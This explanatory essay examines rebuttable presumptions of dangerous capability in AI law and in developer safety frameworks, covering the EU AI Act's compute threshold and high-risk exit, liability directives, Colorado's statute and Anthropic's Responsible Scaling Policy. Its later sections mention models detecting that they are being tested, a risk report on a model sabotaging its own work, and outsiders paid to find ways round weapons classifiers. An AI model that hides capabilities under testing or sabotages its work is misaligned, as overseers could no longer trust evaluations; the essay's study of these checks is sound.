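# Rebuttable presumptions of dangerous capability in AI law and developer frameworks

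## What a rebuttable presumption is and who has to prove what

A rebuttable presumption is a rule that, once someone proves one fact, a second fact that is harder to prove is treated as true unless the affected party shows otherwise. In the textbook example, a sender who proves that she posted a properly addressed letter does not also have to prove that it arrived. The court presumes that it did unless the addressee offers evidence that it didn't.

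Some AI laws and company policies now use rebuttable presumptions for AI models. It is hard to prove that a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, so these rules presume the capability from a fact that is easier to establish. That fact may be the amount of computation used to train the model, or that the developer's tests were inconclusive. The best-known example is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently) has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer may then argue that the model lacks those capabilities.

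The explanatory note to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (2014) lists probability, trial expedience, access to evidence, and legal or social policy as the usual reasons for creating a presumption. Posted letters are presumed received because they usually arrive and receipt is hard to prove by other means. A child born into a marriage is presumed legitimate for a different reason, to avoid making children suffer for what their parents did. For AI models, access to evidence is probably the strongest reason, because the developer has the model, the training records and the test results, and a regulator starts with almost none of them.

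According to the same note, a "conclusive" presumption, which nobody may rebut, is an ordinary rule of law rather than a presumption. A statute that covers every model above a compute threshold, with no opportunity for rebuttal, therefore defines which models it covers without presuming that they are dangerous.

### Training compute, capability evaluations and fine-tuning

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual kind of language model, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers know both inputs roughly before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether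 a model will exceed a compute threshold, which is much of the appeal for lawmakers. But compute doesn't directly measure ability, because better data or training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

A capability evaluation is meant to measure the ability itself. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score), a trial in which the model works through a long task with software tools, or an experiment that compares people with and without the model's help. Success is stronger evidence than failure, because a model that completes a dangerous task must be able to do it, while one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools.

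Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. It can make the model better at a particular job, but it can also stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Any company with access to the model can fine-tune it, and when that company isn't the original developer, it's no longer obvious whose model it is or whose evidence should count.

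### The six parts of a presumption

Rules of this kind differ a good deal in wording, but each has to settle six things, openly or by default:

1. The trigger, meaning the easily checked fact that sets the presumption going.
2. The presumed fact, which the decision-maker then takes as true.
3. Who may rebut it. Normally this is the developer, though a company that has modified someone else's model may want to as well.
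4. What evidence counts. A rule might admit anything relevant, or only tests of the model's abilities and nothing about the safeguards around it.
5. Who decides, and by what standard. The decision-maker may be a court, a regulator or, under a company's own policy, the company's staff. The standard is how sure they have to be.
6. What duties apply meanwhile, between the moment the trigger is met and the moment someone decides.

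Lawyers have written mostly about the fifth item, and most of what follows concerns it. The sixth deserves more attention than it gets. The interval before a decision matters little in a trial about a lost letter, but it matters to a developer whose model stays under testing and reporting duties while a regulator considers its objections. If the decision takes a year, the model may be out of date by then, and even a generous right of rebuttal will have been of little use.

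### The burden of production and the burden of persuasion

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward enough evidence to put a point in dispute. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if doubt remains. In an ordinary civil case, the party with the burden of persuasion has to show that its version is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities.

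The Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* is unusually explicit about how much evidence meets the burden of production. The evidence must be enough "to permit reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist", but it need not convince anyone. If the party opposing the presumption produces less than that, the court must treat the presumed fact as proved.

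American lawyers have two classic theories of which burden a presumption shifts, named after the evidence scholars James Bradley Thayer and Edmund Morgan. Under Thayer's theory, a presumption shifts only the burden of production. It disappears from the case once the opponent produces adequate contrary evidence, which is why the theory is nicknamed the "bursting bubble". Under Morgan's theory, a presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the opponent must prove that the presumed fact is false.

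The United States came close to adopting Morgan's version for its federal courts. The committee notes printed with Rule 301 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* give the history. The advisory committee that drafted the rule wanted presumptions to shift the burden of persuasion, and it rejected the bursting bubble because it gave them too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The House of Representatives thought that went too far and proposed a compromise under which a presumption would count as evidence even after it was contradicted, but would not shift the burden of persuasion. The Senate objected that a presumption is a way of dealing with evidence, not evidence itself, and pointed out that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 troublesome years. The Senate's view prevailed, and under Rule 301, in force since 1975, the party opposing a presumption has to produce evidence, while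 the burden of persuasion stays where it was.

Under the Senate's version, the judge may still tell the jury, after the bubble bursts, that it may infer the presumed fact from the basic one. The fact that a letter was posted, for example, is still some evidence that it arrived, even after the addressee has denied receiving it. Likewise, a large training run would still be some evidence of a capable model after the presumption was gone.

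Rule 301 is a default that other federal statutes can displace, and states may choose differently. North Dakota follows Morgan's approach, requiring the opponent to prove that the presumed fact is more likely false than true. In *Dick v. New York Life Insurance Co.* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the state's presumption against suicide in this way. Once the claimant had shown that the insured man was covered and had died of a gunshot wound, the insurer had to prove that he killed himself.

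Courts have also considered how closely the fact that triggers a presumption must be connected to the fact presumed. The notes in the U.S. Code describe two railroad cases. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi statute that made an injury from a running train prima facie evidence (enough to stand unless answered) of the railroad's negligence, partly because the two facts had a rational connection. In 1929 it struck down a Georgia presumption applied after a crossing accident because it found no such connection between a collision and anyone's negligence. The drafters found the two decisions hard to reconcile and thought *Dick* had removed any constitutional obstacle to shifting the burden of persuasion in civil cases. Still, the lack of a rational connection is the natural objection to a compute threshold, because if compute predicts dangerous capability badly, the presumption rests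 on little more than convenience.

### What Hicks adds

*St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), an employment case decided by the U.S. Supreme Court, clearly shows how little a Thayer presumption requires. Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, showed that he was qualified, that his employer had demoted and then dismissed him, and that a white man eventually filled his post. Under the case law, this raised a presumption of unlawful discrimination. The employer answered that Hicks had committed serious and repeated rule violations.

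The trial judge found that the employer's stated reasons were not the real ones and that a supervisor had manufactured the final quarrel. But he ruled for the employer because Hicks had not proved that the campaign against him was racial rather than personal. The court of appeals reversed. It reasoned that with every stated reason discredited, the employer was no better off than if it had stayed silent, so Hicks had to win.

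The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, by five votes to four. The employer had met its burden of production by offering evidence that would have supported a finding in its favour if believed. The presumption therefore no longer applied, whether or not the evidence was actually believed. Disbelief of the employer's explanation could help Hicks and might even be enough to prove his case, but it did not mean he won automatically. The dissenters complained that this rewarded employers who give false evidence. Justice Scalia, for the majority, conceded that perjury may give a defendant "a chance at the factfinder", but answered that many procedural rules have the same effect.

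Carried over to AI, the dissenters' worry looks more serious to me than the majority allowed for employment cases.

A shallow test would remove the presumption as effectively as a thorough one, provided that a reasonable person could draw a favourable conclusion from it. A developer could therefore benefit from a test run with poor instructions and too few attempts, even without lying.

### One benchmark result under both theories

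A hypothetical statute imposes security and reporting duties on the developer of any model that could substantially help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. The regulator has the burden of persuasion on whether a model has that capability, but the statute presumes it for any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A developer whose model exceeds that amount submits one benchmark result, in which the model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks. The regulator's experts reply that the testers allowed only one attempt per task and no software tools, and that similar models have done much better with more attempts and with tools. A tribunal weighs everything, including the compute, and finds the two sides exactly even.

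The tribunal's first step is the same under either theory. The regulator has proved the trigger, so a developer that offered no evidence would lose. The tribunal then asks whether the benchmark result, taken at face value, would allow a reasonable person to conclude that the model lacks the capability. Suppose it would.

On Thayer's theory the presumption is now gone, and the regulator has to persuade the tribunal that the model has the capability. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the regulator has failed to do so, and the duties do not apply. On Morgan's theory the developer has to persuade the tribunal that the model lacks the capability, so the developer loses on evenly balanced evidence and the duties apply.

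| State of the evidence | Thayer | Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| Developer submits nothing | Regulator wins | Regulator wins |
| Developer's result is too weak to support a finding in its favour | Regulator wins | Regulator wins |
| Result is adequate, evidence evenly balanced | Developer wins | Regulator wins |
| Result is adequate, evidence favours the developer | Developer wins | Developer wins |
| Result is adequate, evidence favours the regulator | Regulator wins | Regulator wins |

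The two theories disagree in only one row out of five, and exact ties are rare, but they disagree over a wider range of cases as the standard of proof rises. If p is the tribunal's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous, and s is the level of certainty that the burdened party must exceed, then under Thayer the regulator wins only if p is above s, and under Morgan the developer wins only if 1 − p is above s. With s at 50 percent, the theories disagree only when p is exactly 50 percent. With s at 75 percent, they disagree whenever p is from 25 to 75 percent, and an honest tribunal's estimate may well fall in that range when the science of testing is immature.

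The result in the example also depends on who had the burden of persuasion at the start. If the statute had made the developer apply for an exemption and prove its case, it would lose the tie under either theory. Regulators' procedures also don't always fit the American categories. The AI Act requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but that phrase alone does not settle what happens in a tie.

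### Presumptions in lawsuits

The presumptions described so far classify a model before anyone has suffered harm, and they determine the company's continuing duties. Presumptions in liability law apply after harm has occurred and determine who pays for it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is the main current example. It covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Under Article 10, the claimant must ordinarily prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires, if the claimant shows a breach of mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the claimant shows that an obvious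 malfunction caused the damage. The court must also presume causation if a defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with it.

A further presumption in the same article seems designed for complicated software. It applies where, even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving defect or causation, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and can show that the defect or causal link is at least likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, but Article 10 does not state how strong the rebuttal must be. Article 11 lists defences that the company must prove, including that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

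A companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have set common rules on "the disclosure of information and the burden of proof" in fault-based claims, according to a draft from the Council of the European Union (2024). The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

### Presumptions that favour the developer

A presumption can also protect the company. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or substantially shape decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If the state attorney general brought an enforcement action, the court was to presume that a developer had used reasonable care so long as it had complied with the relevant section of the act and the attorney general's rules. The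 attorney general then had to rebut that presumption. Companies that deployed such systems had a matching presumption. The drafting was a little circular, because the section contained both the duty of care and the paperwork requirements, but the legislature presumably meant that completing the paperwork would be enough.

No court ever applied Colorado's presumption. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original act was due to take effect on 30 June, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), repealed and reenacted the whole part of the code that had contained the presumption. It drops the duty of care itself but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark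 AI Act With New Framework*. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted when the governor signed that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

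## The EU's high-risk list and the provider's own exit from it, 2021–2026

The EU's list of high-risk uses is older than any of the rules on model capability. It classifies an AI system by its intended use, regardless of the model's capability. The European Commission included the list as Annex III of its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In the final Act, it covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, the annex names particular uses, such as scoring a person's creditworthiness or filtering job applications.

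If a provider intends its system for a listed use, the system is "high-risk". The provider must then manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible, among other duties. The organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, have their own duties.

The 2021 proposal treated every system for a listed use as high-risk and gave providers no exit. Read literally, it imposed the same duties on software that booked job interviews as on software that ranked the candidates. The list was an ordinary rule about coverage until the EU's two legislative bodies, the Council and the Parliament, added an exit, which made it resemble a rebuttable presumption.

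### How the provider came to decide alone

The December 2022 text from the Council, which represents the member states, exempted a listed system from the high-risk category if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision in question. Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023, by what Arnold & Porter's *Three's Company* (2023) called an overwhelming majority. Under that version, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk had to send the national authority a reasoned notification, and the authority had three months to object. The provider could sell the system in the meantime, but it risked a fine if it had classified the system wrongly.

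Parliament's version thus put a burden of production on the provider, who won if the authority stayed silent. *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), a statement AlgorithmWatch issued with 118 organisations that September, still called for a return to the 2021 rule, complaining that a company could "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it. That was a little unfair to Parliament's text, which gave the authority three months to object, but it describes the Act that followed much better.

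Parliament's Legal Service also criticised the exemptions, but Parliament's leading negotiators largely kept them, according to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*. Schmalenberger asked for the Legal Service's opinion and learned that it had written only an informal "non-paper", dated 13 October 2023 (*The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*, 2023). Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reports that the negotiators agreed on wording for Article 6 later that month.

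The final Act of 2024 left out the notification and the three-month window. The provider decides for itself, and no authority has to read or approve the decision before the system goes on sale. By contrast, a provider that contests the Act's compute presumption has to persuade the Commission.

### What Article 6(3) asks

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. The exemption is open only to Annex III systems. AI in regulated products such as medical devices is classified as high-risk by a separate route.

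The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are the fullest guide to the conditions for the exit, which they call a "filter". Under the draft, a system that meets one of the four conditions may leave the high-risk class without a separate assessment of its risk, even if some risk remains.

The same reading also works against providers. If a company ran a large, careful trial showing that its candidate-ranking software treats applicants fairly, the trial wouldn't help it use the exit, because ranking candidates meets none of the four conditions. The exit depends on the job the system does, so evidence of how safely it does that job is irrelevant. In this respect the exit is narrower than an ordinary right to rebut a presumption.

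The first condition covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting free text into structured data, detecting duplicates, or sorting school applications by the grade applied for. Software that makes a value judgement doesn't qualify. A tool that files visa documents into fixed folders can use the exit, but one that labels the same documents "useful" or "less useful" can't.

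Under the second condition, the system must improve the result of work a person has already finished, such as by polishing a drafted text. The Commission stresses that legislators chose "improve" over "review". The system doesn't meet the condition if it proposes a substantially different result, or if its changes affect anyone's rights or legal or economic position.

The third condition lets the software do more by allowing it to look for patterns in past decisions or departures from them. The Act's example is a check on whether a teacher has graded inconsistently. The software may point out a discrepancy, and a person may then change the original decision. But a person must first complete the original assessment, the software may only compare it with earlier ones, and the later human review must actually reconsider the case.

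The last condition is that the task is preparatory to an assessment. A tool that points a benefits official to the relevant legal provisions meets this condition because it supplies general information, but a tool that recommends how to decide a particular claim does not.

A provider can't exempt a system just by adding a human reviewer, though the reviewer's role can help show that the software's own task is procedural or preparatory. A provider also can't split a decision-making product into harmless-looking modules and exempt each one. If the modules together materially influence a decision about a person, the whole product is high-risk. The Commission expressly applies this rule to AI agents that work through linked actions.

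### Profiling

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever exemption condition it meets. The Act borrows its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Merely sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement about them.

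Two of the Commission's examples illustrate this rule. In the first, an employer uses software to check past hiring decisions for signs of bias, working only with anonymised records, and the system is exempt because it meets the third condition. In the second, the software also looks for departures from past hiring patterns, but it evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. It might have met the same condition, but it stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

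Under the profiling rule, many of the systems that made the list controversial cannot use the exit, because most tools that score job applicants, borrowers or suspects are designed to evaluate personal aspects of individuals. The exit remains available mainly for software that handles files, appointments and finished decisions.

### Two recruitment tools

The draft guidelines give two examples. In the first, a vendor sells software that checks whether applicants for a legal post belong to the bar. The software looks up each applicant's membership number in the official register, returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and passes any problem to a member of staff. In the second, a vendor sells software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers in an online assessment and ranks the applicants, and the employer uses the ranking to choose whom to interview.

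Employers use both tools to recruit people, so both are on the list. The register check meets the first condition because it performs a defined task and confirms a fact without assessing the applicant any further. It processes personal data but doesn't evaluate anyone's abilities or character, so it shouldn't count as profiling, and the vendor may treat it as exempt. If the vendor later built the same check into a product that ranks candidates, the exemption would no longer apply.

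The scoring tool fails all four conditions. Scoring is a value judgement, so the task isn't narrowly procedural. There is no finished human work for the software to improve or compare with earlier decisions, and scoring a named applicant goes well beyond preparation. Even if the tool met a condition, it would almost certainly count as profiling and so remain high-risk. Having a recruiter approve each invitation wouldn't exempt it either. The Commission reaches a similar conclusion about a job-matching tool whose users can override its rankings, because the rankings remain a primary input to their decisions.

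Closer cases can depend on a single feature. Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and required skills is exempt. If the software chooses the required qualifications itself, it's high-risk, because those requirements help determine who gets the job.

### The written assessment and the register

Article 6(4) requires a provider that uses the exit to document its assessment before putting the system on the market or into service. Under the draft guidelines, the document should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the list covers the system, which exit condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile people. The provider doesn't have to file the document, but must give it to a national authority on request.

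Article 49(2) requires the provider to register itself and the exempted system in a public EU database, though systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration duty, as part of a package of amendments meant to reduce the cost of complying with the Act. The European Parliament and the Council refused. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left Articles 6(3), 6(4), 49(2) and 80 unchanged and only shortened the registration form. In a recital, they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but wanted its content to be simpler and more proportionate.

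The amendment removed the form's list of member states where the system is available and its short summary of the provider's grounds for treating the system as not high-risk. A provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on, but no longer has to tell the public why it thinks the condition applies. The full reasoning stays in the written assessment, which authorities can request but journalists, competitors and rejected applicants cannot.

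The measure is presented as simplification, but it saves little work, because a provider that has written the full assessment can summarise it in a few minutes. It also removes a good deal of useful information. An outsider can do little with the bare claim that a tool performs a "narrow procedural task", but a sentence or two of reasons might show that the tool in fact ranks people.

### Reclassification under Article 80

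Article 80 requires a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, to evaluate a provider's decision to exempt a system if the authority has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If the authority finds that the provider was wrong, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance within a set period.

Under Article 80, a provider faces a fine for misclassification if it misses the deadline for correcting the problem, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules. A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it on time therefore avoids this fine, even if it sold the system for years without the required safeguards. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies,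 the maximum is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended that treatment to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps.

The Act doesn't specify who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The authority needs a reason to open the evaluation and has to reach a finding, which suggests that it bears the burden of persuasion. The Commission's draft guidelines suggest that the provider bears it, since they allow the exit only if the provider "can demonstrate" that a condition applies, and they interpret the conditions narrowly as exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Article 80 requires authorities to take the Commission's guidelines into account in their evaluations, so the draft's approach may well prevail in practice. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

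The Omnibus also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, the sole enforcer for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. If the developer of a leading model sold a recruitment tool based on that model, the AI Office would decide whether the tool deserved its exemption. A national authority that suspected a breach could ask the Office to investigate, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it intended to act. Before finding a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings.

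### New dates and unfinished guidelines

These rules have not yet had a real test. Article 6 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of technical standards, with the two new dates as the latest possible, but the enacted text fixes the dates. The European Parliament and Council gave late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

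The delay also increases the number of systems that do not need the exit. A system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that launches a candidate-ranking tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules without meeting any of the four conditions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

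The guidelines are late as well. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission should have issued them by 2 February 2026. It published the draft on 19 May. The consultation was due to close on 23 June but stayed open until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Business groups complained that the draft left legal uncertainty and might bring more systems under the high-risk label, the news service MLex reported. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave a target of the end of 2026 for the final version.

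The Commission can also add to or modify the conditions by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

### Should the interested party decide?

AlgorithmWatch objects that the company with the most to gain from an exemption is the one that grants it. A provider that decides its system is exempt avoids costly duties and only has to write a memo and fill in a short form. It can get the assessment wrong in good faith, and no one may ever check it.

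The Commission defends the exit as proportionate. The high-risk list describes uses broadly, so without an exit the full set of duties would apply to software that sends acknowledgement emails or books interviews. Requiring authorities to approve each exemption in advance would also spare such software, but they would then have to examine many trivial cases. The Act instead lets the provider decide and relies on documentation, registration, later checks and fines to deter abuse.

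That answer is fairly convincing for the tools the exit was built for. AlgorithmWatch and its allies wrote before the final text added the profiling rule, which was in neither the Council's nor Parliament's earlier version. The rule prevents most systems that score or rank people from using the exit. The four conditions also describe functions that an inspector can examine, so they leave a provider less discretion than a general test of "significant risk" would.

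The after-the-fact control is the weaker part, because someone has to notice the mistake first. Anyone may complain to an authority, and equality bodies can obtain a provider's documents through an authority. But while deployers of a high-risk system must tell people that they are using it to make or assist decisions about them, this duty no longer applies once the provider has exempted the system. A job applicant screened out by a wrongly exempted tool may never learn that the tool exists, and the public register will no longer give the provider's reasons. Parliament's 2023 version did not depend on anyone noticing a mistake, because each exemption would have gone to an official at the start.

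Before a provider asks whether a listed system is exempt, it decides whether the system is on the list at all, which depends on the purpose the provider itself has declared. This earlier decision leaves even less of a record. The European Commission would not let a company avoid the list by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. But a provider that concludes, in good faith or bad, that its system is not on the list does not have to write the assessment or register the system under Article 6(4).

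Nobody knows how many systems providers will exempt through the exit. The recital in which Parliament and the Council defended registration gives no estimate, though the number matters to both sides because Parliament's notification system could have handled a few hundred exemptions a year but not tens of thousands. The database should provide the first count after December 2027, but it will miss every system that its provider decided was never on the list.

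## Developers' rules for models that testing cannot clear, 2023–2026

Under the AI Act's exit for listed uses, a provider classifies its own system, and an authority may check the classification later. The companies that build the most capable models also classify their own products, under policies they wrote. These policies, called safety frameworks, are divided into tiers, each of which links a level of dangerous capability to required safeguards.

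A developer's framework needs a rule for models whose test results don't show which tier they belong in. The rule is a rebuttable presumption if the company must use the higher tier until someone shows that the lower one is enough, though the same company supplies and judges the evidence. Unclear results are common because a model's failure on a test is only weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Models can also detect that they are being tested, which further weakens negative results.

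### The first frameworks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. This first version dealt with doubt mainly by committing Anthropic to test every three months and keep a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods), so that no model would pass a danger level unnoticed between tests.

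The margin was hard to maintain. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, because it couldn't confidently predict that far ahead with its methods. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Outsiders learned of these lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk, which was probably true of the models of 2024.

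OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI scored each model from low to critical in four areas of risk and could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower. An internal group reviewed the evidence, the company's leadership decided, and the board could overrule the leadership.

### The "act as though" clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, contained an explicit presumption. It took effect on 14 May 2025 and worked in three steps.

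Anthropic first asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if automated tests in risky domains showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If neither applied, the model needed no further testing.

A notably more capable model went on to a comprehensive assessment, in which Anthropic's staff had to show that it was unlikely to reach a danger threshold, barring surprising advances in methods for improving finished models. If they couldn't, the company promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

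The last step was to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime.

This was a presumption of Morgan's kind, so a model went into the higher tier if the evidence was evenly balanced. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and nobody outside the company had a vote.

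Although the 2025 policy was strict about inconclusive tests, its first step kept a model in its existing tier by default, without a full assessment, if the model was not notably more capable. Other rules on comparable models take the same approach.

### "Found", "not ruled out" and "not tested"

Companies announce their decisions in wording that is easy to confuse. When a company says it found a capability, it is making a claim about the model, and that claim needs positive evidence. Anthropic made such a finding in the September 2026 system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, judging that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon.

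A company that says "we cannot rule it out" is admitting that its test evidence is too weak to show whether the model has the capability. Under the 2025 clause, the same safeguards would apply as if the company had found the capability, which is why news reports tend to confuse the two situations.

A company that says "We have not tested" may have thought testing unnecessary or may not have done it yet. Either way, a reader learns little about the model.

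A softer formula has become common since then. In the Mythos 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of a higher threshold, which covers models that could functionally replace rare expert talent in weapons work. A company that has to rule a capability out must also say how much uncertainty is too much.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model to which Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed this threshold. It applied the safeguards because it could not clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for every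 earlier model.

One experiment shows why testing may not clear a model. Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. People with only the internet scored about 25 percent on average, while people who also had Opus 4 scored about 63 percent, each with a margin of error of about 13 points. The result shows that the model helped with planning on paper. It doesn't show that a novice could have carried out the plan, but it gives little reassurance that one couldn't.

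Anthropic did rule out the next threshold up, which concerned help to state weapons programmes, so the model did not need ASL-4. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2 because Anthropic could still show that it did not need ASL-3.

Under its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic screened for weapons work using classifiers, separate models that check what users ask and what the model answers, and paid outsiders who found ways round them. To prevent theft, it also tightened control of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), for instance by requiring a second person to authorise access.

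The presumption was rebuttable. Anthropic committed to further testing and reserved the right to relax the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Newer models then made that question moot, and in its July 2026 policy Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

I think the decision was a sound use of the clause. If Anthropic was wrong, it blocked some legitimate biology questions and spent money on security it didn't yet need, but wrongly omitting the safeguards could have been catastrophic. Anthropic had also prepared the safeguards in advance, which made the default much easier to follow.

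Eight days before the release, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security requirement, which it was about to have to meet for the first time. According to its version history, the requirement had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that security had to withstand, while version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor.

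### When the tests ran out

The clause proved harder to apply to AI research. Version 2.2 set a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company could rule this out by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By early 2026, models scored so close to the maximum on most of the relevant tests that the scores no longer distinguished a safe model from a dangerous one.

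In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic did not treat the model as having crossed, but it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report was close to the written case that crossing the threshold would have required.

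The main evidence was an internal survey. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined it in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five did not at first choose the lowest answer. Anthropic followed up with all five. Four then chose the lowest answer, and one never answered the question directly.

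The lowest answer on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent and one who put it at 1 percent would have given the same answer. Agreement on that answer could show at most that the capability was less likely than not. That would meet the ordinary civil standard of proof, but it falls far short of ruling the capability out. METR also objected that the survey's title and opening told employees its purpose, and that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work.

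METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low, but it thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a key field of research. Those months of use were good evidence by May, but Anthropic could not have relied on them when it decided to release the model in February.

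### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, replaced most of this scheme. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Version 3.4 (2026) has been in effect since 8 July.

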